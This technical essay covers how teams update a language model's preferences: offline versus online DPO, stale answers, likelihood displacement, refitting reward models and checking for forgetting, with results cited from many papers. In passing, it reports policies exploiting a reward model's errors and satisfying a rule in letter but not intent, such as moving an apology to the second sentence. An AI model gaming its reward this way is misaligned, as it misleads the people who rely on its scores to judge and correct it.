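| Fresh answers, human labels | The current model | People reading every pair |
| Fresh answers, AI judge | The current model | Computation, and a check of the judge against people |

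A public dataset is the fastest source of pairs, but it records what other people preferred in the past. When preferences have changed, it is useful mainly for its prompts, or for answers that the team can relabel.

Logs are useful because the deployed model wrote the answers in them. However, most products show one answer at a time, so their logs contain ratings and retries rather than pairs. The team has to show some users two answers or construct the pairs afterwards. A busy product can gather this feedback quickly (Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a full update cycle in about five hours), but a small one may need weeks.

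Human labelling of fresh answers is slow. At one minute per pair, 5,000 pairs take about 83 hours. Ten labellers could finish in a little over a working day, not counting the time to write guidelines and check that the labellers agree. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) write in *SAIL* that developers usually collect human preferences before training starts because of expense and complexity. Their method avoids most of this labelling by letting the model judge its new answers using what it learned from an initial dataset. This does not help when preferences have changed, because the initial dataset holds the old ones.

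An AI judge is much faster, and the team can change its preferences by rewriting its prompt. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* by changing the answer length the judge was told to prefer. A model trained with a judge told only to prefer helpful answers wrote about 120 tokens per answer. Asking for "helpful and short" answers cut this to about 90, and asking for very short ones cut it to about 40. Human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, still above the SFT model's 3.19.

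This is fast relabelling rather than fast adaptation, because Guo and colleagues trained each version separately over thousands of steps instead of updating the first. Length is also easy to describe in a prompt, so a preference that people recognise but can't put into words would be a harder test for the judge.

### Fresh answers compared with a fixed set

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs made before the run. In online training, the current model writes new answers throughout the run, and these are labeled immediately.

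*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training while giving both the same information about preferences. An 11-billion-parameter preference model took the place of human labellers and marked the preferred answer in every pair in four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled answers the policy had just written. Both used IPO, which is similar to DPO but has a squared loss.

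At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Except on one chat dataset, this policy did little better than the ordinary offline runs, although it had seen exactly the same answers as the online policy. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. It therefore seems to matter that the model trains on a pair while it is still likely to write similar answers.

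Pairs written by the finished online policy hardly improved a policy trained on them offline, even though the online policy was far better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one answer in each pair. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

These experiments are old, used models that were small even then, and kept preferences fixed. The online runs needed a labeller that could mark a new batch at every step, which in practice meant a separate preference model. Online training of this kind brings back the component DPO was supposed to remove, and when people's preferences change, the team has to update that component first.

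Guo and colleagues instead used a general-purpose language model as the labeller. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, judged pairs of answers from the much smaller PaLM 2-XS while DPO trained the smaller model on those judgements. They compared this online method with offline DPO on existing human labels. Human raters preferred the online model's Reddit summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8% of the time, and called the rest ties. The online model also won 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness. On summaries, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

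These margins probably overstate the benefit of fresh answers, because the labeller changed too. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO on 82% of summaries in an automatic evaluation. With a smaller judge it won 47%, and with a judge the same size as the policy it won only 36%. So fresh answers labelled by a weak judge did worse than old answers labelled by humans.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* raises a related objection. It attributes almost all the gains from AI feedback to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the SFT examples, which leaves a lot for the feedback step to improve. The form of the feedback may matter too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that an AI judge's scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two answers did. A team could therefore have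 the judge score each answer, then pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

### How stale the answers may be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explored the range between offline and fully online training with an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One copy of the model wrote answers while another trained, and the researchers varied how many training steps passed before the writing copy received the new weights. An answer checker labelled the solutions to maths problems, and a reward model labelled the chat answers.

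| Writing copy refreshed | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the differences among the refreshed runs are mostly noise. Refreshing occasionally was about as good as refreshing at every step, and never refreshing was clearly worse. The chat comparison may be somewhat unfair to offline training, because the offline run reused the same pairs on every pass through the prompts while the refreshed runs had new answers to learn from. The chat runs made about 47 passes, using 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps.

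Answers become stale as training changes the model, so staleness is measured in training steps. If labellers take three weeks and nobody trains the model in the meantime, its answers are still on-policy when the run begins. A thousand pairs at 32 per step make a run of 31 steps, which is within the range that worked for maths and somewhat beyond the longest interval that worked for chat. For a small update, training on a single set of answers from the current model is therefore probably close to online training. A longer update would gain more from stopping halfway to collect new answers.

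Laboratories study staleness mainly because waiting for fresh answers wastes hardware. One answer in a batch can take much longer to generate than the others, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to speed up RLHF by training on slightly old answers instead of alternating strictly between generating answers and training on them. Follow-up work from 2026 mostly concerns GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

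In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval and the learning rate together on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to one over the interval, so refreshing every 20 steps instead of every 10 would roughly halve it. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before collapse. A run with a lower learning rate can therefore look stable for longer and still collapse.

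*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the instability. Methods like GRPO reweight old answers by how likely the current model is to write them, and with very stale data a few answers get enormous weights. The paper's correction lowers the learning rate when this happens, and it kept training stable on answers 128 steps old. The DPO loss has no such reweighting, so these limits don't carry over directly. But the number of steps alone is probably a poor measure of staleness for DPO too, because the learning rate also affects how much the model has changed.

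### How both answers in a pair can become less likely

Training on pairs that leave out the model's usual answers has another risk. Suppose a model answers a question in one, two or three sentences, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The new pairs come from another model and contain only two- and three-sentence answers, and labellers prefer the two-sentence ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that training can change only one weight, which controls brevity. Making an answer one sentence shorter multiplies its odds by the same factor each time, and training raises that factor from 1 to 4.

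| Answer | Before | Relative weight after | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence (in no pair) | 60% | 60 × 16 = 960 | 88% |
| Two sentences (chosen) | 30% | 30 × 4 = 120 | 11% |
| Three sentences (rejected) | 10% | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1% |

The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 4. With beta at 1, the implicit reward now predicts an 80% preference for two sentences, and the loss has fallen as it should. But the model writes two sentences just over a third as often as before, and nearly always gives an answer that nobody labelled.

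Razin and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely.

Pairs from the current model would have exposed the problem. Two answers drawn at random would pair one sentence with two 36% of the time, and two sentences with three only 6% of the time. If labellers also prefer two sentences to one, six of these pairs will favour the longer answer for each one that favours the shorter. If training still makes answers too short, one-sentence answers will appear in even more pairs in the next batch.

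*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism called the squeezing effect. A language model gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes one word down also raises every other word's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. For example, if three words have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, pushing down the third with a step of size 2 changes them to about 85%, 15% and 0.04%. The second word loses nearly half its probability, although the step was aimed at a word the model rarely used.

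DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which cancels this side effect as long as the two answers have the same preceding words, but no longer exactly once they diverge. Off-policy pairs are more prone to the side effect because their rejected answers are often already unlikely. If the rejected word is the model's most likely word, the same kind of step takes probability away from it, as the team intended.

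Real runs show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen answers in the original datasets became less likely in all their experiments, with the steepest drops in the offline ones. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they ranked fewer than half of those pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. This is another reason not to judge an update by its ranking accuracy.

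In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online maths runs, by contrast, the log-probability of the chosen answers did not fall much. Adding an SFT term to the loss, the usual remedy for such a fall, did not help in these runs. The term may help mainly when the answers are stale or come from another model.

### When answers from elsewhere are good enough

Pan and colleagues have the best evidence that off-policy pairs can work well. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained only with SFT. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and they paired answers of different ranks. On the UltraFeedback prompts, training on pairs with no on-policy answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 34.5%.

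The quality of the chosen answer affected the win rate most. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved. Changing only the quality gap within each pair, while keeping the chosen answers identical, moved the win rate by about one point.

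On-policy answers still helped. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen answers were poor, the same change added only about two points.

Pan and colleagues also show that if the chosen answers are fixed and the current model writes all the rejected ones, DPO becomes nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and SFT reached 35.8%. A company whose editors have already written model answers in the new house style could reasonably try SFT first.

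Tang and colleagues found that training on pairs from a much better model barely improved their policy, which is hard to reconcile with the findings above. Their policy was a tenth the size, and in that test both answers came from the same strong model, so the answers may have differed little. But pairs with one answer from an early version and one from a late version differed more and worked no better, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

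Pan and colleagues measured quality with a general reward model, but an answer can score well on it and still show the habit the new labels are meant to remove. When the preference has changed, the chosen answers have to be good by the new standard.

More recent work on reinforcement learning also supports the use of old answers. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on competition maths and code generation with fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) describes another off-policy method that stayed accurate as the delay between sampling and training grew, and outperformed online DPO, on tasks that included preference tuning. But in asynchronous training the old answers come from earlier versions of the same model, so this work supports reusing a model's own past samples more than it supports using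 answers from other models.

### The collection rounds for Llama 2 and Llama 3

According to its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta gathered more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches. The reward model could quickly become less accurate as the chat model's answers changed, so Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning.

Meta trained Llama 2 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. For Llama 3 (2024), it switched to DPO, which simplified the training step, but it still had to collect new comparisons for each of six rounds. Labellers compared answers from two different models, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and could edit the better answer to improve it. Each round of DPO trained mainly on the most recent batches, which contained answers from the best models of the previous rounds.

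### How many pairs an update needs

Nobody seems to have a good general estimate. The available figures come from very different experiments:

| Experiment | Labelled pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, small artificial tasks | 50 | Almost no change in DPO's ranking accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues, Open Assistant 2 | 4,603 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 20.9% |
| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 41,633 | From 12.7% to 36.5% |
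| Lanchantin and colleagues, online chat run | About 47,000, from 1,000 prompts | From 32.0% to 62.8% |
| Guo and colleagues, online DPO | 256,000 | Behaviour visibly changed |

Pan and colleagues' two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in size, so the larger gain cannot be attributed to the number of pairs alone. Guo and colleagues' figure of 2,000 steps of 128 pairs comes from training at a low learning rate, and a higher rate might have changed the model's behaviour sooner. They concluded that a single user could not produce enough feedback to personalise a model in this way. Lanchantin and colleagues needed few distinct prompts only because a reward model could repeatedly label new answers to the same prompts. Only Singhal and colleagues varied the number of pairs while holding everything else constant, and they went no higher than 50. Pan and colleagues and Guo and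 colleagues started from models that had had SFT but no preference tuning, so their figures describe a first round of preference tuning rather than an update.

Some researchers now try to get more out of each expert judgement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 plays the expert and writes detailed comments. Haiku also serves as the reward model, using these comments to score further plans. Unlike a preference label, a written comment can explain what is wrong with a plan.

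For a narrow change, a few thousand pairs from the current model seem a reasonable first batch, since gains have appeared at that scale and a small group of labellers can produce that many pairs in days. A broad change, or the reversal of a strong habit, may well need more. The team can check by training on a quarter of the pairs, then half, then all, and comparing the resulting models' answers on held-out prompts. If the win rate still rises when training goes from half the pairs to all of them, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off well short of the target, the cause is more likely the answers in the pairs or the training settings.

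## Updating through a reward model instead

A team can also update its reward model with the new preference pairs, then run reinforcement learning again to train the policy against it. The team can retrain the reward model from its original weights on the old and new pairs together, or adjust the current reward model on the new pairs alone.

Refitting the reward model on the new pairs alone is risky if they cover only part of what people want. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness while training an early assistant at Anthropic. Reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at ranking answers by the other. Refusing is often the safest answer but the least useful one, so what a model learns about one quality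 can be wrong for the other. Reward models trained on both sets of comparisons learned to rank answers by both qualities.

Refitting on all the pairs has a different risk, which depends on the reference model in the KL penalty. Take the earlier example, where 80% of the old labels favour answer A and 80% of the new ones favour B. If there are equally many of each, half of all the labels favour A, so the refitted reward model gives both answers the same score. RLHF has the same formula for the best policy as DPO. With beta at 1, it gives these chances of answering A:

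| Labels behind the reward model | Last checkpoint as reference | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new | 80% | 50% |
| New only | 50% | 20% |

A team that pools all its labels but keeps the last checkpoint as the reference ends up where it started, because equal scores don't move the policy away from the reference. The old labels count twice, once in the pooled data and once through the reference, which already reflects them. After a refit on all the pairs, the original model is normally the right reference. If the old labels are wrong by today's standard, the team also has to delete, relabel or down-weight them, as with DPO.

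Refitting the reward model alone doesn't change what users see, because the policy writes the answers, unless the system samples several answers and shows the one with the highest score. In an experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked one. Average scores on benchmarks with long answers rose by 5.8 to 10.3 points, depending on the reward model, without further training of the policy.

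A team could act on new preferences before training the policy by sampling 16 replies to each prompt and using the updated reward model to choose one, though this requires generating 16 times as much text. The choice is also limited to replies the policy already produces. If 10% of an assistant's replies open without an apology, 16 independent samples will include at least one such reply 81% of the time, but this falls to 15% if only 1% of replies do.

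### What a separate reward model is good for

DPO skips fitting a reward model, but this leaves the team without a scorer separate from the policy. A reward model can label any number of new answers from the policy, including answers to prompts that no person has labelled. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training on unlabelled prompts from the GSM8K training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised accuracy on the benchmark from 46% to 62%. The benefit depended on the reward model. A 13-billion-parameter one trained only on UltraFeedback produced worse results with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts.

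A team can also test a reward model before any policy training, for example by checking whether it ranks held-out new pairs correctly. This will catch a failed refit early, but it does not reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be, as results for four reward models in the same paper show. RewardBench, in the second column, is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

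| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from picking the best of 16 | Policy's average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback only | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback only | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest of the four policies, though all four scored within 1.2 points of each other.

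A reward model can also score any policy's answers, so a team that switches to a new base model can keep its reward model, whereas a team using DPO has to repeat the training on the preference pairs. The reward model and the policy can also differ in size. In the table above, 70-billion-parameter reward models were used to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. However, a reward model is less reliable on answers from a policy whose answers weren't in its training data, and the same problem arises when its own policy changes.

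### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model can go out of date even while people's preferences stay the same, because training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the reward model learns from the SFT model's answers, but reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards high-scoring answers that look less and less like those in its training pairs. The score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it stalls or falls.

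More labels on the SFT model's answers would not solve this. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and the approximation that best fits the old answers is generally not the best fit for the new ones.

Bai and colleagues used a simple test that any team with enough labels could copy. They split their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors.

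The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi_i$ is relatively likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 6. Every 100,000 training samples, the reward model is refit with these weights, the current policy becomes the new reference, and PPO continues.

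An 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labelled the pairs and judged the results. On Reddit posts, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written ones 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. The gains on a chat dataset were only about three points. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

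Reweighting may explain only a minority of the gain. In a single run on summaries, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. PPO with the old reward model and the moving reference reached 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the gain. The weights Ackermann and colleagues used were also very mild. Raw ratios vary enormously for long answers, so they raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely then keeps about 95% of its weight. The moving reference is useful here because the preferences never changed. Neither reweighting nor a moving reference helps a team whose preferences have changed, because the labels still reflect the old preferences.

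*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports another symptom of staleness: as the policy trained, the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt moved closer together, giving a weaker training signal. The method refits the reward model on the old pairs, but before each step it adjusts the model to spread out its scores on fresh, unlabelled answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the policy's helpful answers to the SFT model's 39% of the time after the first round, 62% after the second and 73% after the third, but only 67% after the fourth. The spreading step rewards differences between scores regardless of which answer scores higher, so it adds no information about which answer is better. This may be why the gains stopped.

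Unlabelled data can also help when an update covers new topics. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled text from one domain while making its internal representations of that text similar to those of unlabelled text from another domain. This raised ranking accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in moving from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. It raised the correlation with human grades from 0.52 to 0.58 in moving from short arguments to student essays, but a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86. A few labels from the new domain would probably help more than the technique.

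### Weekly updates in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of the full cycle with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from the latest policies, added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on all of it, and used those to train new policies. They trained new models each round instead of continuing with the previous ones, which avoids counting old labels twice.

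Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which leaves fewer differences to compare. Anthropic therefore gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. Comparisons still became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of pairs from the earliest models but only 67% from the latest.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings to check that the newer answers mattered, and not just the growing amount of data. One policy used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The other used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split equally among the early models, a middle stage in which a reward model had picked the best of several samples, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

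This shows that a large laboratory could run the cycle weekly in 2022 and that doing so improved its models. But Anthropic was looking for the same qualities throughout, so this isn't evidence of how quickly a model can adopt a changed preference.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of four schedules

Retraining both models every week is expensive, and a team could instead adjust them a little after every batch of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared the options at Google DeepMind. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had had SFT but no preference tuning. The training set had 200,000 different prompts, in batches of 64, with one choice between two answers per prompt. They tested four schedules:

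- **Offline.** The starting model writes all the answers. The reward model trains once on all the choices, and then the policy trains against it.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, both models go back to their starting weights and train on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
- **Online.** After every batch, both models take small steps from where they are.
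- **Uncertainty-guided.** This works like the online schedule, but the algorithm also selects which two answers to send for labelling.

In the online schedule, labels arrive in batches of 64, one per prompt. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them chosen at random. After the reward model trains on these choices, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on a second pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. The policy then writes answers to another 64 prompts and trains on two pairs for each, using only the reward model's scores. Each batch of 64 labels therefore gives the policy about 256 pairs to learn from.

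For the uncertainty-guided schedule, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicts the labeller's choice. The algorithm sends the two answers on which these predictions vary most for labelling. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would give the reward model almost no new information. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

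The uncertainty-guided schedule matched the offline schedule's results with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model. Their best version did better than offline RLHF but was "not competitive" with their online method. They don't name the losses they tried, so it is unclear how well this result represents carefully tuned online DPO. Still, it is the most direct evidence that training through a reward model can make better use of new labels as they arrive.

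With earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then suddenly collapsed. The cause may be how the policy learns from a pair of answers. Each answer gets a signal equal to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance, the signals are 0.3 and −0.3, so training pushes that answer up and the other down with equal strength. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With a nudge of 0.05 (a made-up value, as they don't publish theirs), the signals become 0.35 and −0.25.

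In their experiments, the nudge prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also prevented it, but gave worse results. They don't explain why the nudge works. Lowering the probability of some answers may shift it to text that nobody has scored, as in the squeezing effect, and the nudge may make up for this by slightly raising the probability of everything the model has just written. The SFT term that some teams add to DPO does something similar for chosen answers.

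These results warrant caution, partly because no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the labeller. The same model also scored the final policies, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have looked good. Asghari and colleagues expect a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves, in the offline case to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the number of prompts they had. They also say that they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

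The main limitation for a team updating a model is that the simulated preferences never changed. Reversed preferences could be harder to learn through online training, because a reward model that takes small steps from its current weights would first have to unlearn what it learned from the old labels. It would be easy to extend the experiment by switching to a different simulator halfway through.

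### Whether DPO's implicit reward generalises as well

A team using DPO could label fresh answers with the policy's own implicit reward instead of training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of reward, trained on the same pairs, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 points at worst.

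This made a clear difference to further training, though it sounds small. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO model with an AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1% and ran two more rounds of DPO on new answers it had generated. The win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from the trained reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the implicit reward's greater dependence on exact wording. A trained reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Two answers that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the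 words that could have replaced it, so a paraphrase of a chosen answer may lose reward.

Razin and colleagues showed this in a small experiment where the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The trained reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the answers were reworded, the trained reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which means it usually ranked disagreement above agreement in the new wording.

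The results were less extreme with real data. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test pairs | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

However, the implicit reward did better on maths and code. That advantage disappeared when the models trained on maths, where both kinds of reward were close to chance on chat and code. Razin and colleagues also found a ten-point gap on new pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues had found none. The two groups used different models and settings, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

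A common explanation for the weaker implicit reward is that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, although the model could not produce any, so a model can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to write them.

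A DPO model may therefore learn a new preference only for the wording used in the new pairs. For example, a model that has learned to drop "I'm sorry, but" might still open with "Apologies". A team can check for this by rewording the answers in some held-out pairs and seeing whether the implicit reward still ranks them correctly. This reliance on wording might also help explain why the reward models in Singhal and colleagues' test learned more from 50 new pairs than the DPO models did.

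### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

A better reward model is only useful if it leads to a better policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods on five datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference pairs for both. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks on every dataset, but by a mean of only 0.7 points. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

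PPO can also fail in more ways. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 64.1 after DPO and 65.8 after PPO with a large reward model. With a different mix of prompts, the same PPO setup averaged 58.9, below the model's 61.3 before preference tuning.

Later results are mixed. Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO with ordinary PPO, or with GRPO for their largest model, in six combinations of model and task, and DPO did better in three and worse in the rest. On Reddit summaries, PPO led by 19 points with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, while DPO led by more than 17 with the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Most of these results come from a single run, and such large swings suggest that tuning matters at least as much as the method.

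In the same experiments, DPO did better than PPO when labels were few and worse when they were many. This is relevant to updates, which often have few labels, but all the comparisons start from an SFT model. Nobody seems to have compared PPO and DPO on a second round with changed preferences.

### Rewards written as rules

When a preference is simple enough to write down, a team may not need new human labels. In 2024, OpenAI described a method called rule-based rewards, which it used to control how its models refuse unsafe requests. A language model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". A formula turns the results into a score, which OpenAI added to the ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. To change the style of refusal, the company can edit the statements or their weights.

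Later rubric methods apply the same idea to other subjects. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, gives each prompt its own checklist. For a medical question, the checklist might include the facts and warnings a good answer should contain. The policy then trains on a score for how well its answers meet the checklist. Guo and colleagues used a looser version of the same approach when they told their AI judge to prefer shorter answers.

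Editing a rule takes minutes, but the policy still has to train against the new reward before its answers change. The team should check the grading model against hand-marked answers, since a misread rule will affect every score. The policy may also satisfy a rule without doing what the team wanted, for example by moving an apology to the second sentence when the rule forbids opening with one.

An old reward model can also outweigh a new rule. Suppose the reward model was trained on preferences from people who liked apologies, and scores apologetic replies 1 point higher on average. If the new rule subtracts only half a point for an apology, reinforcement learning will still favour apologies. The team then has to give the rule more weight or refit the reward model, which requires new labels.

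## Finding out what the update has damaged

An update can succeed on its new pairs and still make the model worse. A company that trains its assistant to give shorter answers may later find that the assistant has stopped mentioning safety warnings or writes worse Korean. Researchers call this forgetting. It won't appear in the training log, which covers only the new pairs.

### Scoring the old objectives again

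The basic test is to keep some held-out pairs or prompts from every earlier round, and to score the model on all of them before and after the new round. Suppose a company has trained its assistant first on tone, then on tax questions, then on brevity, with these scores out of 100:

| | Tone | Tax | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 70 | | |
| After round two | 66 | 64 | |
| After round three | 60 | 67 | 72 |

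The usual summary is backward transfer, the average change in each earlier objective between the round that trained it and the latest round. If $m_{k,i}$ is the score on objective $i$ after round $k$, and there have been $N$ rounds, then

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big(m_{N,i} - m_{i,i}\big)$$

Tone has changed by −10 and tax by +3, so backward transfer, the average change, is −3.5. The average makes the loss in tone look smaller than it is, so a team should also look at each objective separately. It should look at the final scores as well, because a model that never learns anything has nothing to forget and gets a backward transfer of zero, the same as a model that learned well and forgot nothing.

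The score for a single objective can also hide losses. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains question by question. It also corrects for guessing, which matters on multiple-choice tests. If two models both guess at random on yes/no questions, the second will appear to have forgotten the answers to 25% of them, because the first is right and the second wrong a quarter of the time. In the example above, with four options per question, guessing would account for only about 1.3 of the 10 losses.

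The choice of tests matters at least as much as the arithmetic. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters on legal data. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4% and its answers became shorter. A team that ran only the two standard tests would have found nothing wrong. CapTrack draws on 28 existing benchmarks and also covers default behavior, such as what the model refuses and how much it writes, which preference tuning is most likely to change.

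### Two rounds of DPO on four datasets

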